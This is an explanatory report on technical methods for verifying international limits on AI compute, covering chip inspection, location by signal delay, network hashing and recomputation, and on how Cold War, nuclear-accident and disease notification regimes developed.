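Before visiting a site to check its number of chips, inspectors would ask for a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the delivery records. At the site, they would pick machines at random and compare the serial numbers with the list. They would not need to check every machine. If 1,000 of the 20,000 chips were dummies, checking 60 chips at random would give inspectors about a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy, because the chance that all 60 were genuine would be 0.95^60, or about 5%.

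A serial number on a label is weak evidence that a server is genuine. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe the 2026 indictment alleging that three men linked to the US server maker Super Micro smuggled servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas bearing the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the identity of everyone who accompanies the inspectors and confirming that the equipment works. A stronger but slower test is to switch on a chip and have it sign a message with the secret key its manufacturer stored inside it, which a replica could not do without a copy of the key.

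A chip count is valid only on the day of the inspection unless something stops the operator from moving the chips afterwards. Inspectors could put tamper-evident seals on the server cases and point cameras at the exits. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera in view of another, so that anyone who tampered with one would be recorded by the other. They also warn that AI can now produce a convincing fake video feed in real time. On a live video tour, the inspector could make faking harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as hold up a code or open a particular rack.

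An inspector could also demand that the owner deliver a particular chip to a nearby office within 24 to 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald think this would be little trouble for owners, who already swap out faulty chips. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre, technicians replaced about 0.45% a year. Avellar and Grunewald rate chip delivery and on-site inspection as highly effective, and video inspection as moderately effective.

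However, Avellar and Grunewald designed these checks for American chips abroad, where the US government can make inspection a condition of sale. A Chinese company would be very unlikely to deliver one of its own chips to an American consulate. The US and Chinese governments would need a neutral office near each site, because a more distant office would require a longer deadline, which would give the owner time to fetch the chip from somewhere else.

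Physical inspections need no new technology, and MIRI thinks they could begin almost immediately. Getting permission to enter is harder, particularly at sites with RAND's higher security levels.

### Location by signal delay

Inspectors who cannot visit a chip may still be able to work out roughly where it is. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key and returns it, and the server measures the round-trip time. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A round trip of 10 milliseconds means at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 kilometres. If the server was in Singapore, the chip could not be on the Chinese island of Hainan, roughly 2,000 kilometres away.

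With several servers, the chip must be in the area where all their circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that the delay also depends on the route and on how busy the network is. Both make replies slower, so the true distance is usually well below the limit. An owner can delay a reply to make a nearby chip seem far away, but cannot make a distant chip reply faster than light allows. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one could come from either a nearby or a distant chip.

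This is accurate enough to show that a chip is in the right part of the world, but not in the right building. For that, the server would have to be very close to the chip. A round trip of 0.1 milliseconds would put the chip within 15 kilometres of the server, but the host country would have to allow the other side to run one there.

An attacker who extracted the secret key could defeat the method, because any computer near the server could then answer in the chip's place. MIRI considers this the main security problem, since current chips are not designed to keep a well-resourced attacker from extracting their keys. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes relying on tiny physical differences between chips instead. Someone would record how each chip responds to certain tests before it is sold, and the server would later check both the response and the delay. The responses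 should be harder to copy than a key, but the method would not work for the millions of chips already in use unless somebody recorded their responses first.

Developers have built a basic version of delay-based location checks for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is working on a version that will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5–12.5 million a year. In March 2026, a US House committee unanimously approved a bill that would require some form of location check on exported AI chips.

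A test on a rented cloud chip shows why the measuring stations' own locations matter. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports that 169 stations around the world got a response from the machine. One recorded a round trip of less than a millisecond, which was impossible from its registered location. That location was wrong, and the calculation discarded the station's result because it did not fit the others. Rival parties to an agreement would probably each want to inspect the stations before accepting their measurements.

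Delay measurements also work only while a chip is switched on and connected to a network. They could not find chips stored in a warehouse, or chips in a secret data centre that never responded to network requests.

### Recording what enters and leaves

Inspectors can know where chips are without knowing what the chips are computing. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, a person standing beside a computer can learn almost nothing about its calculations without special tools. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) therefore propose recording all data that enters or leaves a data centre, in a form that reveals nothing until someone asks to check it.

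Their design uses hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data. Any change to the data produces a different code, and nobody can work out the data from the code alone. The procedure has four steps:

1. Devices on every cable between the data centre and the outside world calculate hashes of the passing traffic.
2. The other government receives only the hashes. A passive splitter, which divides a beam of light in two, lets the operator see exactly what is being sent.
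3. The operator stores the original data.
4. Later, the other government picks some hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

The operator cannot falsify records after learning which ones the inspectors have chosen, because the new data would not match the old hashes. But the operator could hide messages in parts of the traffic that nobody normally reads, such as spare fields in the address information or the exact timing of each packet. The device overwrites the spare fields with random numbers that both sides help to generate, and it evens out the timing. It does not address messages hidden in the text that users send to a model, a problem Cankaya and colleagues leave for later research.

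They intend the design for data centres with 100,000 chips or more, and estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Inspectors would still have to make sure that no other cable or radio link left the building. The design makes it difficult to send out the results of secret work, but a developer could still secretly train a model and use it on site. Catching this would require additional taps between the chips, which Cankaya and colleagues are studying separately.

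MIRI favours a simpler check that requires no access to data or code. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, for example, 128 and allow only slow connections between groups. Each group could still run a model that answers users' questions, because text involves little data, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. An update for a model with a trillion parameters might fill two terabytes. At one megabyte per second, sending it once would take 23 days. Even if compression made the update a hundred times smaller, sending it would take more than five hours, and a training run needs many such exchanges. The method would be less reliable against training techniques that need very little communication, and it would slow down legitimate training.

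### Recomputing random samples

Once an operator can no longer change its log, inspectors can check whether the log is accurate. They choose a segment at random, such as one user's question and the model's answer. A trusted computer then runs the declared model on the same question and compares the result with the recorded answer.

This is difficult because a model can give different answers to the same question. Language models usually choose at random among likely words, and small rounding differences can change the result even with the random choice turned off. In one experiment, researchers turned it off, gave a model the same input 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs.

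*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by having the operator and the checker use the same starting value for their random numbers. In tests, more than 98% of the tokens then matched exactly, and where they differed there were usually only two or three alternatives. When an operator secretly ran a compressed version of the model, which is cheaper to run, the method distinguished it almost perfectly from the real one after 300 tokens. Checking an answer also takes less computing time than producing it, because the checker can process the complete text at once.

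The test is less sensitive if the operator's chips differ from the checker's. With one of the models, Karvonen and colleagues found that the smallest change they tested was harder to detect when the honest answers came from two generations of Nvidia chips. They tested models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, much smaller than frontier models, and checked how models answer questions rather than how developers train them.

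#### How many checks are enough

Suppose an operator has falsified 1% of the segments in its log. One random check has a 0.99 chance of picking a genuine segment, so the chance that 300 checks all pick genuine segments is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The inspectors therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. This is true however long the log is, so 300 checks are enough for a thousand chips or a million.

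However, 1% of three months' work is about 6 × 10^23 FLOP at the site with 20,000 chips and about 3 × 10^25 FLOP at a site with a million chips, so inspectors at the larger site would want to detect a smaller share. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding false records that make up 0.1% of the log.

These figures depend on several assumptions:

- **The log is complete.** If the operator never recorded the secret work, every segment in the log could be true and no number of checks would find a problem. This is why the inspectors also need network taps, power meters or some other independent measure of how much work the chips did.
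- **The operator commits to the log first.** If it knew in advance which segments the inspectors would choose, it could falsify others.
- **A check always recognises a false segment.** If it did so only half the time, 300 checks would have a 78% chance of success instead of 95%.
- **Honest segments pass.** If one honest segment in a thousand failed by accident, 300 checks would produce at least one false alarm about 26% of the time.

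*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, one researcher's working draft of a system for rival states, warns that an agreement would soon collapse if governments treated every technical fault as a violation, and that cheats would have an easy excuse if they dismissed every mismatch as a fault. The draft recommends testing the system for typical errors beforehand and agreeing on steps for investigating a mismatch. It adds that the checks can deter cheating without being perfect, because a government that wants to remain in the agreement has to avoid being caught even once.

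The accuracy that recomputation would need is disputed. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that checks on how chips answer questions would substantially slow secret training only if they met at least one of three conditions. Inspectors would have to account for more than 95% of the chips' computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or recompute outputs accurately enough to limit the data an operator could hide in them to 0.01% of capacity. The essay adds that, to its author's knowledge, no prototype has met any of these conditions. The 2% of tokens that can differ in Karvonen and colleagues' tests might leave some room for hidden data, so a method that easily detects the wrong model may still not stop a determined state from cheating.

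### Testing the right model

If an agreement required safety tests before release, a developer could cheat by submitting a weaker model than the one it deployed. MIRI suggests running the tests inside the sealed area of a chip that supports confidential computing. The chip could prove that the tested model was the deployed one, without revealing the model to the testers or the test questions to the developer.

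This is already practical on a small scale for work that is not very sensitive, but the technology is less mature for larger models. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), confidential computing on AI chips did not yet support jobs that use several chips, while frontier training runs use thousands. State attackers might also be able to break into the sealed area. Even a genuine result may be misleading, because researchers still can't reliably measure many of the properties that governments care about.

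### Pilots and estimated readiness

Several groups moved from designs to equipment in 2026. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes two of the projects. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is combining network taps with Karvonen and colleagues' method on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is testing verification equipment on H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team of attackers decides how to test Lucid's equipment and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo has not yet reported results from either project.

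| Check | State of development in 2026 | Estimated time until use |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting and counting chips | Established | Immediately, with access |
| Cameras and live video tours | Used in other fields | About a year |
| Location by signal delay | Basic prototype; Nvidia is developing a product | About a year for export controls; longer against a hostile state |
| Network taps with hashes | Published design; pilot under way | A few months for a demonstration; unclear for a whole data centre |
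| Recomputing samples | Successful tests on smaller models; pilot under way | A few years, including a jointly trusted data centre |
| Monitoring processors added to existing chips | Designs | Up to two years to develop and test, then time to install |
| Monitoring built into new chips | Research | Two years to never |

The last estimate comes from the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by independent scientists. The most optimistic experts thought hardware for verification between states could be in large-scale production after two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it was impossible. The board suggests starting with self-reporting and records that are hard to falsify. Developers would notify their government or an international body before a large training run, and the company renting them the chips would confirm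 the notice before granting access. This would be easier to set up than new hardware, but it would not cover a developer that owned its chips or rented them in a country outside the system.

The table's shortest estimates also assume fairly weak opponents. Avellar and Grunewald's one-year figure is for catching smugglers and dishonest companies. A government would be harder to catch because it can forge documents, control the local network and order its citizens to stay silent.

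### Leaks, and chips from the other side

A declaration can be sensitive even if it contains no model weights or code, because it might show which company is building the largest cluster or how much computing power an army has. The technical designs limit what each check reveals. Delay measurements can show a chip's general region without giving an address, and hashes reveal nothing about the data. But somebody eventually has to examine the original records, which would require the jointly trusted data centre.

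Neither side would trust a data centre full of the other's chips, because a manufacturer could hide a harmful function in a chip. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that found that no single inspection method could rule this out against a highly capable opponent. Their network device avoids this problem because it does not require both sides to trust the same processor. The splitter has no software and is simple enough to inspect, so each side can use its own processor to read the same signal and check the hashes. The working draft for rival states applies a similar idea to the secure facility, where several computers from different suppliers would repeat each check in isolation. The facility would release only a short answer in an agreed format.

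This duplication adds to the cost of verification. The draft's target is to keep that cost below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. For a $6.4 billion data centre, those limits would be $640 million and $64 million.

#### China's move to Huawei chips

Some of the methods closest to use depend on American companies. Nvidia can add a location check to its own chips, but Chinese developers increasingly use Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei has no obvious reason to install a system that responds to American servers. New chips would also be harder to track if China produced more of its own. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) relies on the Taiwanese company TSMC making almost all advanced AI chips. With more Chinese production, inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well.

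Recomputing samples would also be more complicated. The checker would need its own Ascend chips to reproduce the results closely, or would have to accept larger differences, which would make cheating easier. Network taps and power meters work regardless of who made the chips, so they are better suited to an agreement between the United States and China.

For now, Huawei's low output limits the problem. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, Huawei would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028 even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory.

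### Estimating a site from outside: Huawei's Horinger data centre

Governments can check part of a declaration without anybody's permission. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, uses satellite images, company statements and other public information to estimate the size of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. It estimates that the site's Ascend chips have the computing power of 81,000 H100s, use 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion, including buildings and equipment. The site has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

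In images from March 2026, one building had cooling towers but no visible vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI judged that it was not yet fully in use. By May the tower fans were turning and cars were parked outside, and Epoch AI counted the building as operational. Another building became operational in August, roughly doubling the site's capacity in three months.

To estimate computing power from cooling equipment, Epoch AI has to know which chips the buildings contain. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about one kilowatt for each H100, so 170 megawatts would mean 170,000 H100s. Epoch AI's estimate is about half that, because the Ascend chips are less efficient than H100s. An observer who mistook the chips for Nvidia's could therefore wrongly accuse China of hiding half of its computing power. Epoch AI also has to estimate how full the buildings are, and uses a reported figure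 of about 76% for the area.

Satellite images can't show what the chips are doing. If China declared that Horinger had 20,000 chips with the power of an H100, the images would be good evidence that the declaration was wrong. But if China declared 80,000 and promised to use them only to answer questions, the images could not show whether it kept the promise.

### Hidden sites and small clusters

Horinger is easy to find because it is large and nobody is trying to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well different methods would find smaller sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or hotel. A cluster of 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container and may have no distinctive features.

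In one test, software that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit of 10,000 chips rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They add that nobody can completely rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government works hard to conceal them.

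Whether such sites matter depends on what the agreement forbids. At the speed used above, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need almost eight years for a run of 10^27 FLOP, but only a month for 10^25 and about three days for 10^24. Some hidden sites would therefore be tolerable under an agreement with a high limit, but not under one as strict as MIRI's. Better training methods and distributed training will make small sites more useful over time.

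Sales records help investigators estimate how many chips could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had located the sites of only 15%. They think investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million chips in one place could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about a month. The missing chips are much more likely to be scattered among many small owners, but investigators would have to find most of them before an agreement's other checks could be convincing.

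Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites will become impractical before the other parts of verification do. They also find that existing proposals focus more on monitoring known sites than on finding hidden ones. They do not recommend shifting all research to detection, because progress on it may be harder.

### What could begin as a joint trial

Governments could test several of these checks now without agreeing to any limits. Bucknall and colleagues rate verification among the safer areas for rivals to cooperate on.

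In the easiest trial, each government would choose an ordinary commercial data centre, and the other would estimate its chip count and power use from outside. They would then exchange the true figures and let inspectors check a random sample of machines. The trial would show how accurate outside estimates are for both Nvidia and Ascend chips. It would also give officials practice in handling visits before they had to negotiate access to more sensitive sites.

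Researchers could also test recomputation on a model that anyone can download, such as Kimi K3, so that neither side has secret weights to protect. The two sides would run the same questions with the same random starting values on their own chips and count how many tokens matched. The results would show how much mismatch a checker should allow for when comparing American and Chinese hardware. Karvonen and colleagues have already published software for this, although somebody would probably have to adapt it to Ascend chips.

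A trial of delay-based location could use chips that their owners had volunteered and measuring stations in third countries. Inspectors would know where some of the chips were and would try to locate the others. The main purpose would be to measure how often the method gives wrong or useless results on real networks, since the physics is not in doubt.

Network taps would need a more hostile test. The two governments could set up a small cluster of older chips in a neutral country, install the monitoring equipment and invite teams from both sides to hide a training run from it. Older chips would cause fewer problems with export controls, and the cluster would contain nothing worth stealing. Each government would have some reason to withhold its best method of cheating, so a failed attack would be weaker evidence about the taps than a successful one. The organisers should therefore include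 independent teams and pay them for every weakness they publish.

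## What became of earlier notification measures: military exercises, nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks

Governments have exchanged notices about large military exercises, nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks for decades, but inspections clearly followed only for military exercises. Those inspections began just after the Soviet Union changed leaders. This record matters because supporters of small technical steps often expect governments to accept inspections later if they begin by exchanging notices.

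### Military exercises in Europe

During the Cold War, an army gathering for an exercise could look much like one about to invade. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the United States, Canada and almost every European country promised to notify each other of large exercises. The promise was political rather than legal, and nobody had a right to check the notices. The same 35 countries agreed on much stricter rules in Stockholm in September 1986. The table draws on the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*.

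| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Exercises covered | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Soviet territory covered | Within 250 km of its European borders | Everything west of the Urals |
| Foreign observers | If the host chose to invite them | Compulsory invitation from 17,000 troops |
| Largest exercises | No restriction | Banned above 40,000 troops unless announced a year ahead, and above 75,000 unless announced two years ahead |
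| On-site inspection | None | Up to three a year in each country, with no right of refusal |

A country that doubted another's compliance could name an area and demand to inspect it. The other government could dispute the reasons but could not delay the visit by doing so. It had to reply within 24 hours and admit the team within 36 hours of the request. Up to four inspectors then had 48 hours to survey the area from the ground or the air, with their own maps, cameras and binoculars. The host could keep them out of military installations such as barracks, but they could still find an undeclared division in the field.

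No country had to accept more than one inspection a year from the same country. Governments carried out only five inspections in 1987, according to *A New Treaty, A New Agency*, an official US history. Lundin (2019), in *Lessons Learned from the Process towards CSBMs and Disarmament in Europe*, argues that so few inspections mattered more for establishing the principle of inspection than for preventing a surprise attack. As a young Swedish diplomat at the time, he saw armed forces in several countries, not only the Soviet Union, resist inspection.

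Stronger treaties soon followed. In December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which they destroyed about 2,700 missiles while each side's inspectors watched. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) of 1990 limited tanks, artillery and aircraft, and also provided for inspections. *Overcoming the Second Cold War*, Kosaka's study of British, French and US archives, concludes that Stockholm prepared the way for inspections under both treaties and under later ones on strategic nuclear weapons and chemical weapons.

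### Earlier steps or a new Soviet leader?

The notices agreed at Helsinki had led to no inspections in eleven years. NATO proposed inspections a week after the Stockholm conference opened in January 1984, but the two sides spent the first eighteen months arguing about what the conference was for. NATO wanted measures that could be checked, while the Soviet Union wanted declarations, such as a promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

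The biggest change between 1984 and 1986 was in Moscow, where Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985. In June 1986, he invited the Soviet negotiator in Stockholm, Oleg Grinevsky, to a Politburo meeting and supported him on inspection against the chief of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeyev. In August, Akhromeyev had to go to Stockholm to announce that the Soviet Union accepted inspection. Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, credits Gorbachev, his foreign minister and Grinevsky with overcoming opposition from the KGB and the military, and finds that the Chernobyl accident in April 1986 was not decisive.

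The Soviet military had practical reasons to object. Lundin retells a story in which Grinevsky tried to persuade an earlier chief of staff, Nikolai Ogarkov, that notices and openness would help the Soviet Union. Ogarkov unfolded a map of recent manoeuvres that showed attacks into West Germany and the areas Soviet forces would hit with nuclear weapons. An honest account of such an exercise would have revealed part of the war plan. AI companies and defence ministries could object to declaring training runs for a similar reason.

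The earlier steps still helped. By the time Gorbachev agreed, the diplomats had a standard form for notices, a 1983 mandate that required any new measures to be verifiable, and much of a draft. They finished less than three months after the Politburo meeting. The countries agreed on inspections because the Soviet leadership had changed, but this preparation seems to explain how they could do so that quickly.

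Kosaka found that West Germany drafted a compromise in June 1986 that would have given observers better access in place of inspection. Britain and West Germany then built a joint proposal on that draft. If Moscow had kept refusing inspection, the conference could well have ended with longer notice periods and no inspectors.

Much of this system has since broken down. The INF Treaty ended in 2019. According to Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia’s withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023), Russia suspended its participation in the CFE Treaty in 2007 and left on 7 November 2023, and NATO members planned to suspend it in response. Belgium explained in its official note, in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, that the treaty depended on reciprocity.

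The Stockholm rules formally continue in a successor, the Vienna Document, which is politically binding on 57 countries (German Federal Foreign Office, *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*, 2025). According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Russia announced in March 2023 that it would no longer take part. Arms Control Today quotes a Russian statement that the country "does not renounce its obligations" but will act according to how others behave. Under either account, Russia's neighbours could no longer rely on receiving notices from it.

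### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In 1983, a group led by the US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed joint US–Soviet arrangements to watch for nuclear incidents around the clock, manage crises and discuss nuclear doctrine. In September 1987, the two governments agreed on a much narrower arrangement, in which each would run a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in its own capital and a satellite link would connect the two. The U.S. Department of State's *Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* explains that the centres were not meant to manage crises.

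At first, the agreement required only notices of missile launches, which the two countries had already promised each other in 1971 and 1972. It also let them add other kinds of notice later and send extra messages as a sign of goodwill. They soon used the link for notices about INF inspections. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, count 1,800 messages in the first year and more than 25,000 under New START, a later treaty on strategic weapons. By 2023, the American centre served 13 agreements and more than 50 foreign partners, and it also handled notices about cyberattacks.

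This is a real expansion, but other treaties created the inspections, and the centres carried the messages. Staff could confirm that a notice came from the other government but not that it was true. Each country could check notices of missile launches with its own satellites and radars.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov acknowledge little public evidence that the centres have prevented a war. They compare two episodes instead. On 11 September 2001, the United States raised its military alert level while the usual link from the Pentagon was down. A US official used the centre to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia". In 1995, Norwegian scientists told Russia's Foreign Ministry about a research rocket, but the message never reached the early warning crews. President Boris Yeltsin put Russia's nuclear forces on high alert.

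The Russian centre was inside the Defence Ministry, so a notice sent there would probably have reached the right people. A warning about an AI incident could get stuck if it were sent to a foreign ministry.

A modest notification measure can evidently outlast the inspection treaties it once served. The American centre's staff tested the line every two hours, and it stayed open after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. New START expired in February 2026, but three months later Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) still ranked advance notice of launches among the most important tools for reducing nuclear risk, although it rated the prospects for arms control as poor.

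China also has some experience of moving from notices to inspections. In 1996, it agreed with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan to limit military exercises near their shared borders and exchange data each year. A second agreement in 1997 reduced the forces within 100 kilometres of the border and provided for four inspections a year. China therefore does not reject foreign inspectors on principle. But those agreements covered border troops, which are less secret than the inside of a frontier AI company, and the reductions applied to both sides.

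### Nuclear accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away, and the Soviet government did not publicly acknowledge the accident until that evening. In September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, and the Soviet Union signed it.

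Under the Convention, a government must give notice "forthwith" of an accident that has released, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may endanger people in another country. It reports the time, place and nature of the accident, and then the probable cause, the size of the release and the weather that will carry it. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. Because it covers likely releases, before any harm has occurred abroad, the Convention is broader than the California and New York rule on stolen model weights.

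The Convention gives nobody a right to inspect the damaged plant. An affected country can ask for more information, and the reporting government should answer as far as reasonably practicable. Neighbours can also test the air for radioactivity. In autumn 2017, stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106, and French investigators traced it to an area between the Volga and the Urals. Russia denied any accident at its plants. Governments probably comply mainly because monitoring abroad makes silence more embarrassing. But monitoring cannot force a government to explain what happened.

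#### Rating the Fukushima accident

Since 1990, governments have used the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) to describe how severe an event is. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below. The country where the event happens chooses the rating.

After an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, Japan's regulator first rated the accident level 4. The head of the French regulator said publicly within days that it was level 6. Japan raised its rating to level 5 on 18 March, then to level 7 on 12 April after estimating the total radioactive release and treating the damaged reactors as one event. Japanese agencies put the release at 370,000 to 630,000 terabecquerels, about 7% to 12% of the release from Chernobyl. The scale has no level above 7, so both accidents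 now had the same rating, and critics objected to this.

Officials rating an AI incident would face the same problems with less to measure. Their first rating would be provisional, and the rating would depend on whether they counted several failures together. If a warning went out only at a certain level, the government with the most to lose would also decide whether the incident had reached that level. Japan could at least revise its nuclear accident rating using measurements that foreign specialists could compare with their own.

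The duty to report nuclear accidents did not lead to inspections. In 1994, governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety, under which they write reports about their plants and question each other about the reports at regular meetings. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have required safety upgrades at older plants. The United States and Russia were among those that opposed it, and in 2015 the parties adopted a non-binding declaration instead. IAEA inspectors do check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, but their powers come from separate agreements, many of which were made before the Chernobyl accident.

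### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations require governments to report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO). Under the version of 2005, they must always report smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, a new subtype of human influenza, and SARS. The list is the model for the immediate triggers that Gomez and colleagues propose for AI. For other events, officials answer four questions:

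- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

An event is reportable if two of the answers are yes. A government has 48 hours to assess a report from its own health services and must then notify the WHO within 24 hours. These deadlines are more precise than the nuclear convention's "forthwith", although the 24 hours begin only when officials finish their assessment.

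The WHO may also use news reports and other unofficial sources. It can ask the government concerned to verify them, and the government should give at least an initial reply within 24 hours. On 1 January 2020, the WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan that it had found through public sources. China replied on 3 January. WHO specialists could not enter the country without China's permission, and an international team investigating the origin of the virus arrived only a year later.

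Whether governments comply depends mostly on whether they expect others to find out anyway and hope to receive help. The regulations set no penalties, and a government that reports quickly can suffer for it.

South Africa notified the WHO of a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron, on 24 November 2021, very soon after its scientists recognised it. The next day, Britain announced a ban on flights from southern Africa, and dozens of countries soon imposed travel restrictions. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for its ability to find new variants. Dutch scientists later found Omicron in samples from 19 and 23 November, so the variant had reached Europe before South Africa's warning.

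The regulations require governments to base such restrictions on scientific evidence and to justify them to the WHO, but the WHO cannot lift a ban. The United States kept its restrictions until the end of December. A government reporting an AI incident would run a similar risk. If Beijing warned that criminals were misusing a Chinese model, Washington could use the warning to justify banning the model or tightening chip controls. Two governments could promise not to use notifications this way, but the promise would be hard to keep after a serious attack.

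By the 1980s, the International Health Regulations required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The 2005 version requires them to report any event that may become an international emergency, including chemical and radioactive hazards. In 2024, governments agreed on amendments that added a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", though the United States rejected them. Even after the Covid-19 pandemic, governments did not give the WHO a right to enter a country and inspect.

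### How AI differs

The earlier notification measures worked best when outsiders could detect the event and both sides could count the same thing, and these conditions are harder to meet for AI.

| | Who knows first | What outsiders can detect | What they can count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military exercise | The army | Troops and vehicles, from satellites | Soldiers and tanks |
| Nuclear accident | The plant's operator | Radiation in the air | Becquerels released |
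| Disease outbreak | Doctors and laboratories | Cases among travellers | Confirmed infections |
| AI incident | Usually the developer | Often nothing until an attack | No agreed measure of danger |

Chatham House, a British think tank, points out that private companies control most of the information about AI systems. Private companies also run nuclear plants and hospitals, but governments license and inspect the plants, and doctors have less reason than AI developers to hide a problem.

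Software also spreads much faster than an army can move. At 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy a two-terabyte model in about 27 minutes. Notice periods of weeks would suit a planned training run, but a 24-hour deadline for reporting a stolen model could be too long. Disease is the closest comparison, since a virus also makes copies of itself. But laboratories around the world can identify a virus from a sample, while someone with a stolen model can run it in private.

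Agreeing on a threshold would be harder still. In Stockholm, NATO wanted notice of exercises above 6,000 troops, while the Soviet side's 1985 draft began at 20,000, about three times as high. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds for regulating AI training that ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a factor of 10,000. Those proposals come from researchers and campaigners rather than negotiators, and bargaining might narrow the gap. But a compute threshold would also become outdated faster than a threshold of 13,000 troops, because the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year.

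Inspectors could count chips as they once counted tanks, but the count would not show how dangerous a country's models are. Tests of dangerous abilities do not yet solve this problem. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in a question's wording can significantly change a model's results. A model that answers biology questions well might also be unable to help a beginner make a weapon.

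### Ready for a crisis, or a substitute for limits?

Chatham House argues that crises seldom create new forms of governance and more often bring existing ones into use. Its main example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which reduces the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. A US-led draft existed years before governments were willing to agree. For AI, Chatham House recommends settling an agreement's main obligations and wording in advance, leaving parts adaptable to the crisis, and relying on existing bodies to enforce it.

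The histories of nuclear accidents and disease partly support this. The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents in 1985, so the drafters of the Early Notification Convention had a text to work from after Chernobyl. WHO members had asked for new health regulations in 1995, and the SARS outbreak of 2003 gave them a reason to finish. But both crises led only to broader reporting, without a right of inspection. Switzerland had a proposal ready after Fukushima but failed to get a binding rule. Chatham House itself accepts that whether a prepared text is used depends on political will at the time. Successful examples are also easier to remember than unused drafts.

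The opposite view is that small steps reduce the pressure for real limits. Kosaka found some support for this in the events of the early 1980s, when hundreds of thousands of people marched against new American missiles in Western Europe. Western governments valued the Stockholm conference partly because it showed they were working on arms control, and they deployed the missiles anyway.

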